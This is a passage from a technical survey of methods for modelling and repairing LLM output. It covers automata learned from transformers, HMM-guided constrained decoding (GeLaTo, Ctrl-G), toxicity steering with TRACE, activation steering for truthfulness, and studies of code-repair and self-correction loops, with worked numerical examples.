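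Da Silva and Yovine then checked the assumption. The transformer accepted 33 of 78 queries with unmatched brackets. When they let the program learn from these answers, the program made 12,001 such queries, of which the transformer accepted 9,535, and the automaton grew to 53 states. The transformer clearly hadn't learned to reject unmatched brackets, but its true error rate is unknown because some of these queries may repeat the same string and the program doesn't choose them evenly.

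The statistical guarantee didn't prevent this mistake because it covers only the samples and verdicts that the program uses, and the program had replaced the transformer's verdict on unbalanced strings with its own.

### When a finite automaton can be exact

Like Zekri and colleagues' exact Markov chain, a finite automaton can match an LLM exactly if it has a state for every possible beginning of the text. This is practical only if the output is short and drawn from a small set of symbols. For example, a number of up to four digits has 11,111 possible beginnings, including the empty string and the complete numbers.

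Learning can reduce the number of states only where different beginnings have similar continuations. This may be true of many decimal numbers, but "The capital of Australia is" and "The capital of Austria is" need separate states. An automaton learned from answers to one prompt also doesn't apply to other prompts, so a tester who has learned how GPT-2 completes Washington's date of birth would have to start again for Lincoln's.

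Even a network trained on the output of a small automaton may not copy it exactly. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports training transformers on three languages that small automata define. On two of them, the transformers predicted only tokens that the automaton allowed. On the third, the best accuracy was 98.3%, and the transformer's activations didn't fully separate the automaton's states.

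If errors at that rate were independent, 92% of five-token strings would have no errors, but only about half of 40-token strings would. Agreement between an automaton and an LLM on short strings may therefore be weak evidence that they agree on long ones.

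## Correcting text while the LLM generates it

An LLM chooses each token based on the text so far, but many requirements concern text that it hasn't written yet. For example, a sentence may have to include a certain phrase, or an answer may have to stay polite to the end. A program could steer the LLM towards such a requirement if it knew, for each possible next token, how likely the finished text was to meet it. The program can't get this probability directly from the LLM, because it would have to add up the probabilities of every possible continuation that meets the requirement.

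Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, fitted a hidden Markov model (HMM) to text sampled from an LLM and did the calculation with the HMM instead of the LLM. Their tool, GeLaTo, handles only requirements that certain keywords appear. Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, extended the method to any requirement that a finite automaton can express, and called the new tool Ctrl-G.

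Unlike LUNA, which groups activations to build its HMMs, these tools learn their HMMs from text alone. They need many samples and the LLM's next-token probabilities, but not its activations. They also repair output with an abstract model, which Song and colleagues left to future work.

### Weighing a token by what may follow

At each step, Ctrl-G multiplies two probabilities:

new probability of a token ∝ (LLM's probability of the token) × (HMM's probability that the finished text meets the requirement, given that token)

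The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the program divides the products by their sum to make them add up to 1.

Suppose an LLM is writing a sentence that must contain the phrase "gets cold". After "In", it gives "summer" a probability of 0.7 and "winter" 0.3. The HMM estimates that the phrase will appear in 10% of the sentences that continue with "summer" and 40% of those that continue with "winter". The products are 0.07 and 0.12, and their sum is 0.19, so the new probabilities are

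summer: 0.07 / 0.19 = 0.37

winter: 0.12 / 0.19 = 0.63

The formula is Bayes' rule. If the HMM's estimates matched the LLM exactly, the result would be the same as letting the LLM write freely and keeping only the sentences that contained "gets cold".

To train GeLaTo's HMM, which had 4,096 hidden states, the researchers drew 200,000 samples from GPT-2 large for each of 40 rounds. GeLaTo's sentences improved as the HMM matched GPT-2 more closely.

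For TULU2-7B, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, Ctrl-G's HMM has 32,768 hidden states and about 2 billion parameters. Roughly half of these parameters describe moves between hidden states, and the rest describe which tokens each state emits.

The formula assumes that the LLM doesn't already take the requirement into account. An LLM fine-tuned to use given keywords already does, so multiplying would count the requirement twice. In that case, GeLaTo takes a weighted geometric mean of the two models' predictions, with a weight of 0.3 on the HMM.

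### Combining the HMM with an automaton

The automaton for "gets cold" has three states. For simplicity, let each word be one token.

| State | After "gets" | After "cold" | After any other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no progress | B | A | A |
| B: "gets" was the last word | B | C | A |
| C: phrase complete | C | C | C |

A sentence meets the requirement if it ends in state C. Ctrl-G calculates the probability of this by working backwards from the last token. At the end of the text, the probability is 1 for state C and 0 for states A and B. With one token left to write, Ctrl-G multiplies the probability of each possible token by the probability for the state it leads to, then adds up the results.

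As a toy example, take an HMM with a single hidden state that emits "gets" with a probability of 0.2, "cold" 0.1 and other words 0.7. The chances of ending in C are:

| Tokens left | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.138 | 1 |

The 0.12 is the sum of 0.1 for writing "cold" immediately and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for writing "gets" again and then "cold".

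Suppose the sentence is in A with three tokens left. If the LLM writes "gets", the chance of success becomes 0.12, and with any other word it becomes 0.02. The formula therefore makes "gets" six times as likely relative to the other words, but the LLM can still write another word. With only two tokens left, the chance of success is zero after any word except "gets", so the LLM has to write "gets" and then "cold".

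That zero guarantees that the text will meet the requirement. The guarantee holds even if the HMM is inaccurate, as long as it doesn't give zero probability to a continuation that would work. A poor HMM mainly makes the text less natural, for example by pushing the LLM towards the phrase too late.

A real HMM has many hidden states, so Ctrl-G calculates a separate chance for every combination of hidden state, automaton state and number of tokens left. It does this once, before the LLM starts writing. During generation, it tracks the automaton's state and the probability of each hidden state given the text so far, then uses those probabilities as weights to average the stored chances. The total computation is proportional to n × m × h², where n is the number of tokens, m the number of arrows in the automaton and h the number of hidden states.

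Developers can build complicated requirements by combining automata that each require one phrase. The intersection of two automata requires both phrases, their union requires at least one, and joining them end to end requires the phrases in a given order. Ctrl-G can also make the LLM fill a gap in a text by requiring the output to end with the text that follows the gap.

### What masking leaves out

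Masking, the more common way to keep an LLM within a format, sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the others. This amounts to Ctrl-G's formula with every nonzero chance of success replaced by 1.

In the weather example, both "summer" and "winter" can still lead to "gets cold", so masking leaves their probabilities at 0.7 and 0.3. The LLM therefore writes "summer" almost twice as often as it would under Bayes' rule, which gives "summer" a probability of 0.37. It may then continue about beaches until only two tokens remain, when the mask forces it to write "gets cold".

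Zhang and colleagues asked for a sentence ending in "in the park". Guidance, a tool that uses masking, produced a fragment about a suspect, ending in "heavily secured.in the park". Ctrl-G produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park". One pair of sentences proves little, but the formula predicts this fault. Masking is probably good enough when almost every permitted token can lead to a natural ending, as in a date.

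### Success rates and fluency

GeLaTo and Ctrl-G both used CommonGen, a test in which the LLM must write a natural sentence containing three to five given words, such as "car", "snow" and "drive". Any form of each word counts. BLEU measures how much the result overlaps with sentences people wrote for the same words. Without fine-tuning on the keywords, GPT-2 large scored 29.0 with GeLaTo and 31.5 with Ctrl-G, compared with 28.6 for the best earlier method. Both tools included all the words every time.

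Fine-tuning on the keywords raised GeLaTo's BLEU score to 34.1, compared with 28.2 for the best earlier method on the same test set. People saw less of a difference on another set of CommonGen examples, giving GeLaTo an overall rating of 2.60 and an earlier method, NADO, 2.54. They rated the quality of NADO's sentences slightly higher (2.73 against 2.70). GeLaTo's more reliable gain is in including the keywords, since NADO included all of them in only 88.8% of its sentences.

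The test closest to practical use had 800 examples from stories. Each method had to continue a story or insert a passage into it. In most examples, the new text had to contain up to three given phrases, have a length within a given range, or both. Crowd workers who didn't know the requirements rated its quality from 1 to 5. "Both" in the table is the share of texts that met the requirements and scored above 3 for quality.

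| | Continuation: quality | Met requirements | Both | Insertion: quality | Met requirements | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TULU2-7B, prompt only | 3.83 | 23% | 21% | 2.71 | 12% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.38 | 43% | 43% | 2.27 | 29% | 2% |
| GPT-4 | 4.40 | 57% | 56% | 3.44 | 36% | 24% |
| TULU2-7B with Ctrl-G | 4.08 | 100% | 92% | 3.67 | 100% | 79% |

GPT-4 wrote better continuations, but it failed to meet the requirements so often that Ctrl-G scored far higher on the combined measure. These are old LLMs, and newer ones may follow such instructions much better.

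The comparison was also unfair to the other methods. Each method, including Ctrl-G, generated 128 versions of every text and kept the most probable one. A program can easily count a text's words and check whether it contains a phrase, so a fairer baseline would have kept the most probable version that met the requirements. GPT-4 would probably have had a suitable version among its 128 in many more cases than the table shows. Ctrl-G would then mainly have the advantage of wasting fewer samples, which matters most for requirements that the LLM almost never meets by chance.

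In the GeLaTo paper's experiments, GeLaTo took 11 to 42 seconds per CommonGen sentence when the program kept the 16 best partial sentences at each step, compared with 6 to 29 seconds for GPT-2 alone. When the program kept 128, GeLaTo took 50 to 128 seconds and GPT-2 alone took 9 to 34. Ctrl-G's extra time per token grows with the size of the automaton but not with the length of the text.

### Turning a detected fault into a requirement

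A small experiment with Ctrl-G comes close to repairing errors that a test has found. TULU2-7B answered 1,319 school mathematics problems, and in 293 of them its working didn't use all the numbers in the question. Its accuracy on those problems was 14.6%, compared with 34.6% overall. Zhang and colleagues then used Ctrl-G to make the working mention the numbers, and took a majority vote over 16 answers. This raised accuracy on the same problems to 28.3%, compared with 24.9% for a majority vote without Ctrl-G.

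That is about ten more correct answers, so the gain could partly be luck. The method also depends on finding a symptom that an automaton can describe. An unused number is such a symptom, but a wrong capital is one only if the developer already knows the right capital.

### Brackets within brackets

A finite automaton can't check brackets nested to arbitrary depth, so Ctrl-G is poorly suited to program code and data formats such as JSON. Scribner, Vergari and Belle (2026), in *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models*, show that current LLMs can't reliably nest brackets on their own. They asked four open LLMs, including DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, for a short sequence of correctly nested square and angle brackets. All four failed consistently, and they did worse with unusual pairs of bracket types than with the round and square brackets common in textbooks.

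If the text has a maximum length, a finite automaton can still check that brackets match by having one state for every possible series of open brackets. With two types of bracket, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, such series at a depth of ten, and each further level doubles the number.

The method that Scribner and colleagues propose, PASTA-G, uses a pushdown automaton, which adds a stack to the finite automaton. Each opening bracket goes on top of the stack, and the matching closing bracket removes it. To find the chance that all the brackets will close in time, PASTA-G splits the problem in two:

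P(all closed in n tokens) = sum over u of P(top bracket closed in u tokens) × P(the rest closed in n − u tokens)

Suppose two brackets are open and four tokens remain, all of them brackets. The inner bracket can close after one token and the outer one three tokens later, or the inner one can close after three tokens and the outer one on the next token. PASTA-G stores the closing probabilities for single brackets and combines them as needed, so it doesn't list every possible stack. The full formula also includes the hidden states.

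PASTA-G's probabilities matched those from checking every possible string of up to ten tokens, but only with tiny, random HMMs with two hidden states. Scribner and colleagues haven't yet used it to steer an LLM. One obstacle is that an LLM's tokens may not line up with the symbols in the grammar.

### Avoiding toxic text

Requirements such as politeness have no exact definition that an automaton could check. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, replaced the automaton with a simple classifier. Their tool, TRACE, gives every token x in the vocabulary a weight w(x) between 0 and 1, and scores a text by multiplying the weights:

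P(non-toxic | text) = w(x₁) × w(x₂) × … × w(xₙ)

Because the score is a product, TRACE can calculate the average score over all possible continuations by working backwards through the HMM, much as Ctrl-G does.

For example, suppose every insult has a weight of 0.1 and every other token a weight of 1. The HMM has a calm state, in which 1% of tokens are insults, and a hostile state, in which 10% are. For simplicity, let it stay in the same state for the next 20 tokens. The average weight per token is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.991 in the calm state and 0.91 in the hostile one, so the expected scores are

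calm: 0.991²⁰ = 0.83

hostile: 0.91²⁰ = 0.15

TRACE would therefore favour a token that leads to the calm state by a factor of about 5.5. Unlike a list of banned words, it can do this even if neither token is offensive in itself.

Weng and colleagues tested TRACE on prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, using 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 large and 1,000 for Gemma-2B. Each model generated 25 continuations per prompt, which Perspective API, an online service, rated for toxicity. DPO, the main alternative in the table, changes the LLM's weights by training it on pairs of better and worse answers. Diversity is based on the share of distinct word pairs.

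| | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 25.4% | 25.6 | 0.87 |
| GPT-2 large, DPO | 2.6% | 21.6 | 0.76 |
| GPT-2 large, TRACE | 2.6% | 27.5 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-2B | 23% | 15.8 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-2B, DPO | 6% | 14.4 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-2B, TRACE | 2% | 17.7 | 0.86 |

A stronger setting reduced the figure for GPT-2 to 1.6%, but raised the perplexity to 29.8.

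These are large reductions for about 10% more generation time. However, TRACE learned its weights from scores by Perspective API, which also scored the results, so it may have learned some of that service's quirks. In a separate check on Gemma-2B, GPT-4o-mini rated TRACE's non-toxicity at 4.69 out of 5, above the original's 4.39 but barely above DPO's 4.65. Weng and colleagues argue that DPO's low perplexity is a sign of repetitive text, and its lower diversity supports this. But GPT-4o-mini rated DPO's text as more fluent, at 3.94 compared with 3.72 for TRACE.

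The classifier's main weakness is that it ignores context. Multiplying by a weight for "not" can't reverse the penalty for "idiot", so "you are not an idiot" would probably score about as badly as "you are an idiot". Weng and colleagues measured an average error (cross-entropy) on toxicity of 0.386 for their classifier and 0.007 for a neural network. TRACE may therefore steer an LLM away from harmless discussions that contain suspicious words.

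This simplicity makes TRACE quick to adapt to new properties. Sampling text from GPT-2 took 18 hours and fitting the HMM took two, but a developer has to do this only once. Training the classifier for a new property then takes about ten seconds. Developers can also combine properties by multiplying their weights. In a test where the text should be both political and non-toxic, TRACE doubled the average score for political content, from 0.17 to 0.34, while 2.7% of prompts still led to toxic text.

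Weng and colleagues also made LLMs imitate 76 characters, using about 300 examples and three seconds of training for each. TRACE scored higher than simple instructions for most characters, but the scores came from the same classifier that had steered its text. Its imitation of Abraham Lincoln began a definition of freedom with "Decisive freedom, subjective freedom, freedom of speech?", which suggests that a high score doesn't guarantee a good imitation.

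### Dead ends

Cao and colleagues had already applied a similar idea to toxicity in *Systematic Rectification of Language Models via Dead-end Analysis* (2023), but without an HMM. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, a dead end is a state from which a bad outcome is certain to follow eventually. In text, this would be a point after which any continuation ends up toxic. Since text rarely reaches such a point, they extended the theory to outcomes that are only probable. A separate, smaller model learns to estimate the risk of each token.

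The basic rule in dead-end theory is that if a choice leads to a dead end with a probability of at least λ, the program should make that choice with a probability of at most 1 − λ. For a token with a 90% risk, the limit is 0.1. If the LLM gave this token a probability of 0.7, the program would have to reduce it to 0.1 or less, but it could leave a probability of 0.05 unchanged. TRACE's formula would lower both, relative to safer tokens. The limit therefore interferes less with an LLM that already avoids the risky token, but it also leaves small risks in place, and these can add up over a long text.

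### Shifting activations towards the truth

All of these methods change token probabilities. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel et al., 2023) instead changes the activations from which the LLM calculates those probabilities. It builds on the observation that a classifier using LLaMA-7B's activations could tell true answers from false ones far more accurately than LLaMA-7B answered the same questions. The method has five steps.

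1. Run the LLM on 5,918 answers to TruthfulQA questions, each labelled true or false, and record the output of every attention head at the last token.
2. Train a linear classifier on each head's outputs. Most heads did little better than chance, but the best classifier was right 83.3% of the time.
3. Keep the 48 heads with the most accurate classifiers.
4. For each of these heads, find the direction from the average output for false answers to the average for true ones.
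5. While the LLM writes, shift each head's output in that direction at every token.

The shift is

new output = old output + α × σ × θ

where θ is the direction with its length set to 1, σ is how much the head's outputs normally vary along it (their standard deviation), and α sets the strength. Suppose a head outputs two numbers, with averages of (1, 2) for false answers and (4, 6) for true ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so θ is (0.6, 0.8). With σ at 0.2 and α at 15, the shift is 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4).

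The shift is the same for every prompt and token, so a developer can also turn it into a weight repair by building it permanently into the LLM's bias terms, which are part of its weights.

TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as a truthful answer, so Li and colleagues also multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones.

| | Truthful | Truthful × informative |
|---|---|---|
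| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% | 30.5% |
| LLaMA-7B, shifted | 49.1% | 43.5% |
| LLaMA-7B, examples in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| LLaMA-7B, both | 53.5% | 51.4% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% | 32.5% |
| Alpaca, shifted | 66.6% | 65.1% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% | 51.5% |
| Vicuna, shifted | 88.6% | 74.0% |

The LLaMA results are more useful for judging the method than the Alpaca result that is usually quoted. Putting a few examples in the prompt worked better than the shift when both used 5% of the questions, and adding the shift to the examples helped only a little. A shift in a random direction did almost nothing, so the direction matters.

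The drawback is clearest for Vicuna, whose share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84% (the last column divided by the one before it). Vicuna also became much worse at predicting ordinary web text, with its loss rising from 2.63 to 3.36 and its perplexity roughly doubling.

The shift found on TruthfulQA helped somewhat on other questions. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 40.2% on a collection of exam questions, and from 46.6% to 51.3% on real Google queries, where it had to rank a true answer above a false one written by GPT-4.

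Later work has made steering look less dependable. AxBench, published in 2025 by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, compared steering methods on two Gemma 2 models and found that prompting the LLM worked better than any of them. In the same year, Joschka Braun and colleagues tried seven types of prompt for finding a steering direction. Each type produced the desired effect on average, but the effect varied widely between inputs and was often the opposite of the one intended. A shift that improves answers on average, as it did for Alpaca, can therefore still make some answers worse.

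### Deciding when to steer

Shifting the activations only when an answer seems to be going wrong could limit the damage. The state values of an abstract model like LUNA's could determine when to shift them, and an answer that stayed in good states would be unchanged.

If the warnings were as unreliable as LUNA's on TruthfulQA, though, the program would shift many true answers and leave many false ones unchanged. If a warning came after the error, the program would also have to restart the answer from an earlier token, because a shift affects only what the LLM writes next.

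In 2024, Bruce Lee and colleagues introduced a simpler trigger, conditional activation steering. It compares the activations for a prompt with a stored direction, such as one associated with harmful requests, and steers the LLM towards a refusal only if the two are similar enough. It uses a single threshold and no state machine. A state machine would be worth the effort only if tracking states through the answer predicted problems better than the prompt alone.

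## Repairing generated code and answers after a failed check

The usual way to repair an LLM's output is to check it with a program and, if the check fails, send the error back to the LLM and ask for another version. This loop needs neither activations nor a state machine, so a repair method based on an abstract model is worth building only if it does better. Much of the evidence about the loop comes from code, where tests can serve as the oracle.

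### A function that fails a test

Suppose an LLM has to write a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list. It writes:

```
def second_largest(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[-2]
```

This sorts the list and returns the second value from the end. For [1, 2, 3] it correctly returns 2. For [5, 5, 3] it returns 5, but the test expects 3. The program then sends the LLM the task, the faulty function and the message "expected 3, got 5". If the LLM works out that the repeated 5 caused the error, it can remove duplicates before sorting:

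```
def second_largest(xs):
    return sorted(set(xs))[-2]
```

This version passes both tests, so the loop ends. If it had failed, the program would have sent the new error to the model and tried again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

Three methods from 2023 differ mainly in where their feedback comes from. Self-Debug, by Xinyun Chen and colleagues, uses the results of running the code and the LLM's own explanation of what the code does. In Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, the LLM criticises its own output. In CRITIC, by Zhibin Gou and colleagues, the LLM checks its output with tools such as a search engine or a Python interpreter.

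*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) tested the repair loop on seven LLMs from 2024 and 2025, with up to five attempts per task. On the 164 short Python tasks in HumanEval, repair raised every LLM's pass rate above its first-attempt level, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points, and most of the gain came from the first two repairs. The LLMs repaired about 77% of programs that used an undefined name, but only 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong result, probably because an error message identifies the undefined name, while "expected 3, got 5" doesn't show the cause.

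### Correction without an outside check

Self-Refine works only if an LLM can find its own mistakes. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by having LLMs review and revise their answers up to twice. With outside help, a program checked each answer against the correct one and stopped the revisions once they matched. Without help, the LLM decided whether to keep its answer. The table gives the accuracy on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions (CommonSenseQA).

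| | First answer | Revised with help | Revised without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

A simple formula explains why revision can do harm. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and b the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

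change in accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × b

Suppose initial accuracy a is 0.95, and revision fixes a fraction f = 0.4 of the wrong answers but breaks a fraction b = 0.03 of the right ones. Accuracy then changes by 0.02 − 0.0285 = −0.0085, a drop of 0.85 percentage points. If the correct answer is known, revision can be limited to wrong answers, so b is zero and accuracy can't fall.

Even the gains with help may involve little correction. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so an LLM that guessed at random among the options it hadn't yet tried would fix 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2 of its wrong answers in two rounds. That would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

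The evidence that unaided revision makes answers worse is weaker for stronger LLMs. With three different review prompts, GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.5 to 3 points lower after revision than on its first answers, a difference of one to six questions out of 200. This suggests that revision didn't help GPT-4-Turbo, but the drop is too small to conclude confidently that it did harm.

Huang and colleagues also questioned the Self-Refine paper's result on a harder version of the keyword test that GeLaTo used. The review prompt had explained the task more fully than the first prompt. With the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the full instructions in the first prompt, the LLM scored 81.8 before any revision, and revision lowered this to 75.1.

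*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared several such methods with asking the same question repeatedly and keeping the most common answer, a vote much like TransRepair's choice among translations. In 36 comparisons on mathematics problems, each at an equal number of generated tokens, no method was reliably better than the vote. In ten of the comparisons, the method was reliably worse, and in all ten the LLM inspected its own output. The LLMs were versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights.

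To isolate the LLM's judgement, Mirzaei compared two ways of choosing from the same eight answers. Either the LLM picked the best answer or a program picked the most common one. On competition mathematics, the program's choices scored 11.3 points higher for the smallest LLM and 17.3 for the middle one, but only 1.3 for the largest, which could be chance. Self-Refine, which has the LLM rewrite its answer, scored 3.6 to 6.3 points lower than choosing the most common answer, even with the largest LLM.

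An LLM that decides when to retry may also never retry. Reflexion, another method from 2023, has the LLM judge whether its answer is correct and retries only if the LLM judges it incorrect. The smallest LLM tested judged every answer correct, although 26% were wrong on one set of problems and 54% on the other.

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues the opposite, and some later evidence supports it. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into LLMs' reasoning. Many LLMs corrected these errors before finishing the answer, even without special training in long reasoning. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' results, because inserted errors may be easier for an LLM to detect than its own. The LLM would usually have been unlikely to write an inserted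 error, such as 7 × 8 = 54, whereas it assigned a fairly high probability to the errors it made itself.

Training can improve self-correction too. In 2024, Aviral Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Gemini models to improve on their first answers, with gains in mathematics and code. LLMs trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1, also recheck some steps before they answer, although *Computational Thinking Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes such corrections as isolated cases. A retry loop then only has to handle the errors that the LLM's own checks missed.

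Two of the LLMs in Arimbur's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoned before they answered. Pro had the largest gain on HumanEval, 17.1 points, but its reasoning text sometimes prevented the test software from extracting the program, which lowered its first score. Some of the gain may therefore come from fixing the format rather than the code.

### Repair or a fresh attempt

A retry gives the LLM another random draw as well as feedback, and the new draw might succeed without the feedback. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, therefore compared repair with an equal number of fresh programs. If an LLM writes n programs and makes m repairs of each, the total is

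n + n × m

Each repair counts as one more program, so ten programs with one repair each count as 20. On APPS, a collection of fairly difficult programming problems, this combination gave GPT-4 a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 programs with no repairs. Two programs with ten repairs each gave only 0.97 times the pass rate of 22 programs with no repairs. Varied starting programs seem to matter more than repeated repairs, probably because some programs are too far from a solution to be worth fixing.

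Poor diagnosis was a large part of why GPT-4's repairs failed. When programmers explained what was wrong with 40 of GPT-4's failed programs, 52.6% of its repairs passed, compared with 33.3% when it used its own explanations. Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations inaccurate, but only 7 of the programmers' 80. An abstract model could help if it located faults more reliably than the LLM does.

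Repairs can have a low success rate and still do better than fresh attempts, because the tasks that remain after a failure are mostly hard. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and an LLM succeeds in 90% of attempts at easy tasks and 10% at hard ones. Its first attempts succeed half the time overall. But 90% of its failures are on hard tasks, so a fresh attempt after a failure has a 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 probability of success, and a repair that worked 25% of the time would be better.

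In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) measured the benefit of feedback separately from the benefit of another attempt. After a failure, the LLM was given either the original task alone or the task with its failed program and one of three additions: only a notice that the program had failed, the test error, or the test error with a request to explain it before retrying. The table shows the share of 378 short Python tasks that Qwen2.5-Coder solved within eight retries.

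| Weights | Task alone | Bare notice | Test error | Error and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

The two smaller LLMs did best when they retried without seeing their failed program. Giving them the test error brought no measurable improvement over telling them only that the program had failed. The smallest LLM scored 12.2 points higher with retries that included the test error than with no retries, so the usual comparison against no retries would have made the feedback look useful.

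Verma attributes the harm to anchoring. When the LLM could see its failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% when it couldn't. The harm was smaller for LLMs with better first attempts, which fits this explanation because a nearly correct program is worth editing.

Larger LLMs may benefit more from feedback. In Arimbur's tests on HumanEval, Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% of the tasks with repairs and 90.9% with five fresh attempts, a difference of four tasks. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did better with fresh attempts, solving 79.9% compared with 76.8% with repairs. But the repairs used a temperature of 0 and the fresh attempts used 0.8, so the feedback may not explain the whole difference.

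Arimbur also claims that repair always uses fewer tokens than generating fresh programs, for example 112,000 compared with 231,000 for the 70B model. But repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while the experiment apparently generated all five fresh programs for every task. About 83% of the first attempts passed. If fresh generation had also stopped at the first success, it would have used fewer tokens than repair, roughly 80,000 at most, assuming similar lengths for all tasks.

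### Predicting a failure before the first token

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) combined a retry loop with a classifier on activations. The LLM was Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion weights, and the 444 tasks were competition problems from LiveCodeBench. Like SAPLMA, the classifier uses the activations of one layer, but from the last token of the prompt, before the LLM has written any code.

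The classifier's predictions of whether the first program would pass had a ROC AUC of 0.881, averaged over 50 random splits of the tasks into training and test sets. For each split, Di Cicco chose the layer using only the training tasks, so the score isn't inflated by picking the layer that happened to do best on the test tasks.

Prompt length alone gave a ROC AUC of 0.657, perhaps because harder tasks have longer descriptions. To remove the effect of length, Di Cicco used a linear fit to predict each of the 2,560 activation values from prompt length, then subtracted the prediction. The ROC AUC fell only to 0.842. Nonlinear classifiers given only the length did no better than 0.657.

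The tasks varied in difficulty, though, and Di Cicco didn't control for this. The classifier may mainly recognise hard tasks, which a program could perhaps do from the text. Testing it within each difficulty level would show whether the activations contain anything more specific.

The first program passed on 178 tasks and failed on 266. The retry loop solved only 20 of the failed tasks (7.5%). The LLM had up to four more attempts at each one, with its previous program and the error in the prompt, and these attempts solved 14, 5, 1 and 0 tasks, respectively. In Arimbur's HumanEval tests, the seven LLMs repaired between 30% and 73% of their failures, but the tasks were easier and most of the LLMs were much larger. Qwen3-4B's limit of 1,024 tokens per attempt may also have cut off some longer solutions.

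Without a comparison with fresh attempts, it's unclear whether the feedback helped. Di Cicco also wanted to know whether a successful repair shifts the activations in a characteristic direction, but 14 successes at the first repair were too few to tell. Since repair rarely worked, a developer could still use the classifier to send tasks with a high predicted risk straight to a stronger LLM.

### Patches that pass for the wrong reason

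A retry loop stops when the tests pass, even if the program is still wrong. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, studied this problem with GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. The LLMs had one attempt at each of 832 bugs in Java programs. Besides writing a patch, which is a change meant to fix the bug, they had to do one of three things:

- identify the tests that fail because of the bug
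- predict which lines of code run during those tests, before and after the patch
- write new tests that fail on the buggy program and pass on the developers' corrected version.

GPT-5 did best overall, but it identified exactly the right tests for only 40.9% of the bugs, and only 48.4% of its new tests were valid. Better understanding was associated with better patches. GPT-5's score for identifying relevant tests, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision with the share of relevant tests found, averaged 0.61 when its patch passed the developers' tests and 0.21 when it failed. This doesn't prove that understanding produced the better patches, since some bugs are easier both to understand and to fix.

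In the line-prediction task, the LLM predicted which lines of the buggy program would run, then wrote a patch. In the test-writing task, it saw the same code and failing tests but wrote the patch first and new tests afterwards. GPT-5's patches passed for 55.9% of the bugs in the line-prediction task and 46.5% in the test-writing task. DeepSeek-R1 showed a similar gap, though Claude's was only 1.8 points. Working out what the code does before changing it may therefore help, although each LLM gave only one response per case.

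Cai and colleagues also inspected 812 outputs by hand and judged 590 of the patches wrong. In nearly half of these, the LLM had changed code that wasn't the cause of the bug. About 97 of the wrong patches passed all the developers' tests, so a retry loop would have accepted them.

More tests could catch such patches, but an LLM that misunderstands a bug may put the same mistake into its tests. Suppose the LLM had repaired `second_largest` like this:

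```
def second_largest(xs):
    top = max(xs)
    return max(x for x in xs
               if x != top and xs.count(x) == 1)
```

This version ignores every repeated value, not just the extra copies. It passes the tests for [1, 2, 3] and [5, 5, 3]. The LLM might then add a test that expects 3 for [7, 5, 5, 3], where the right answer is 5. The patched version returns 3 and passes, so the test appears to confirm the repair. The original function returns 5 and fails, as would any correct function.

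Cai and colleagues found nine tests of this kind among 185 flawed ones. They could recognise these tests because they had the developers' corrected programs, which don't yet exist for a new bug. A test written by the same LLM that wrote the patch is therefore weak evidence that the patch is correct, unless someone independently checks the test's expected result.

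## Markov models built from outputs and agent actions

Like a retry loop, some abstract models need only the LLM's output. Their states come from what the LLM writes or does, so a tester can build them even for a closed LLM.

### Grouping answers by meaning

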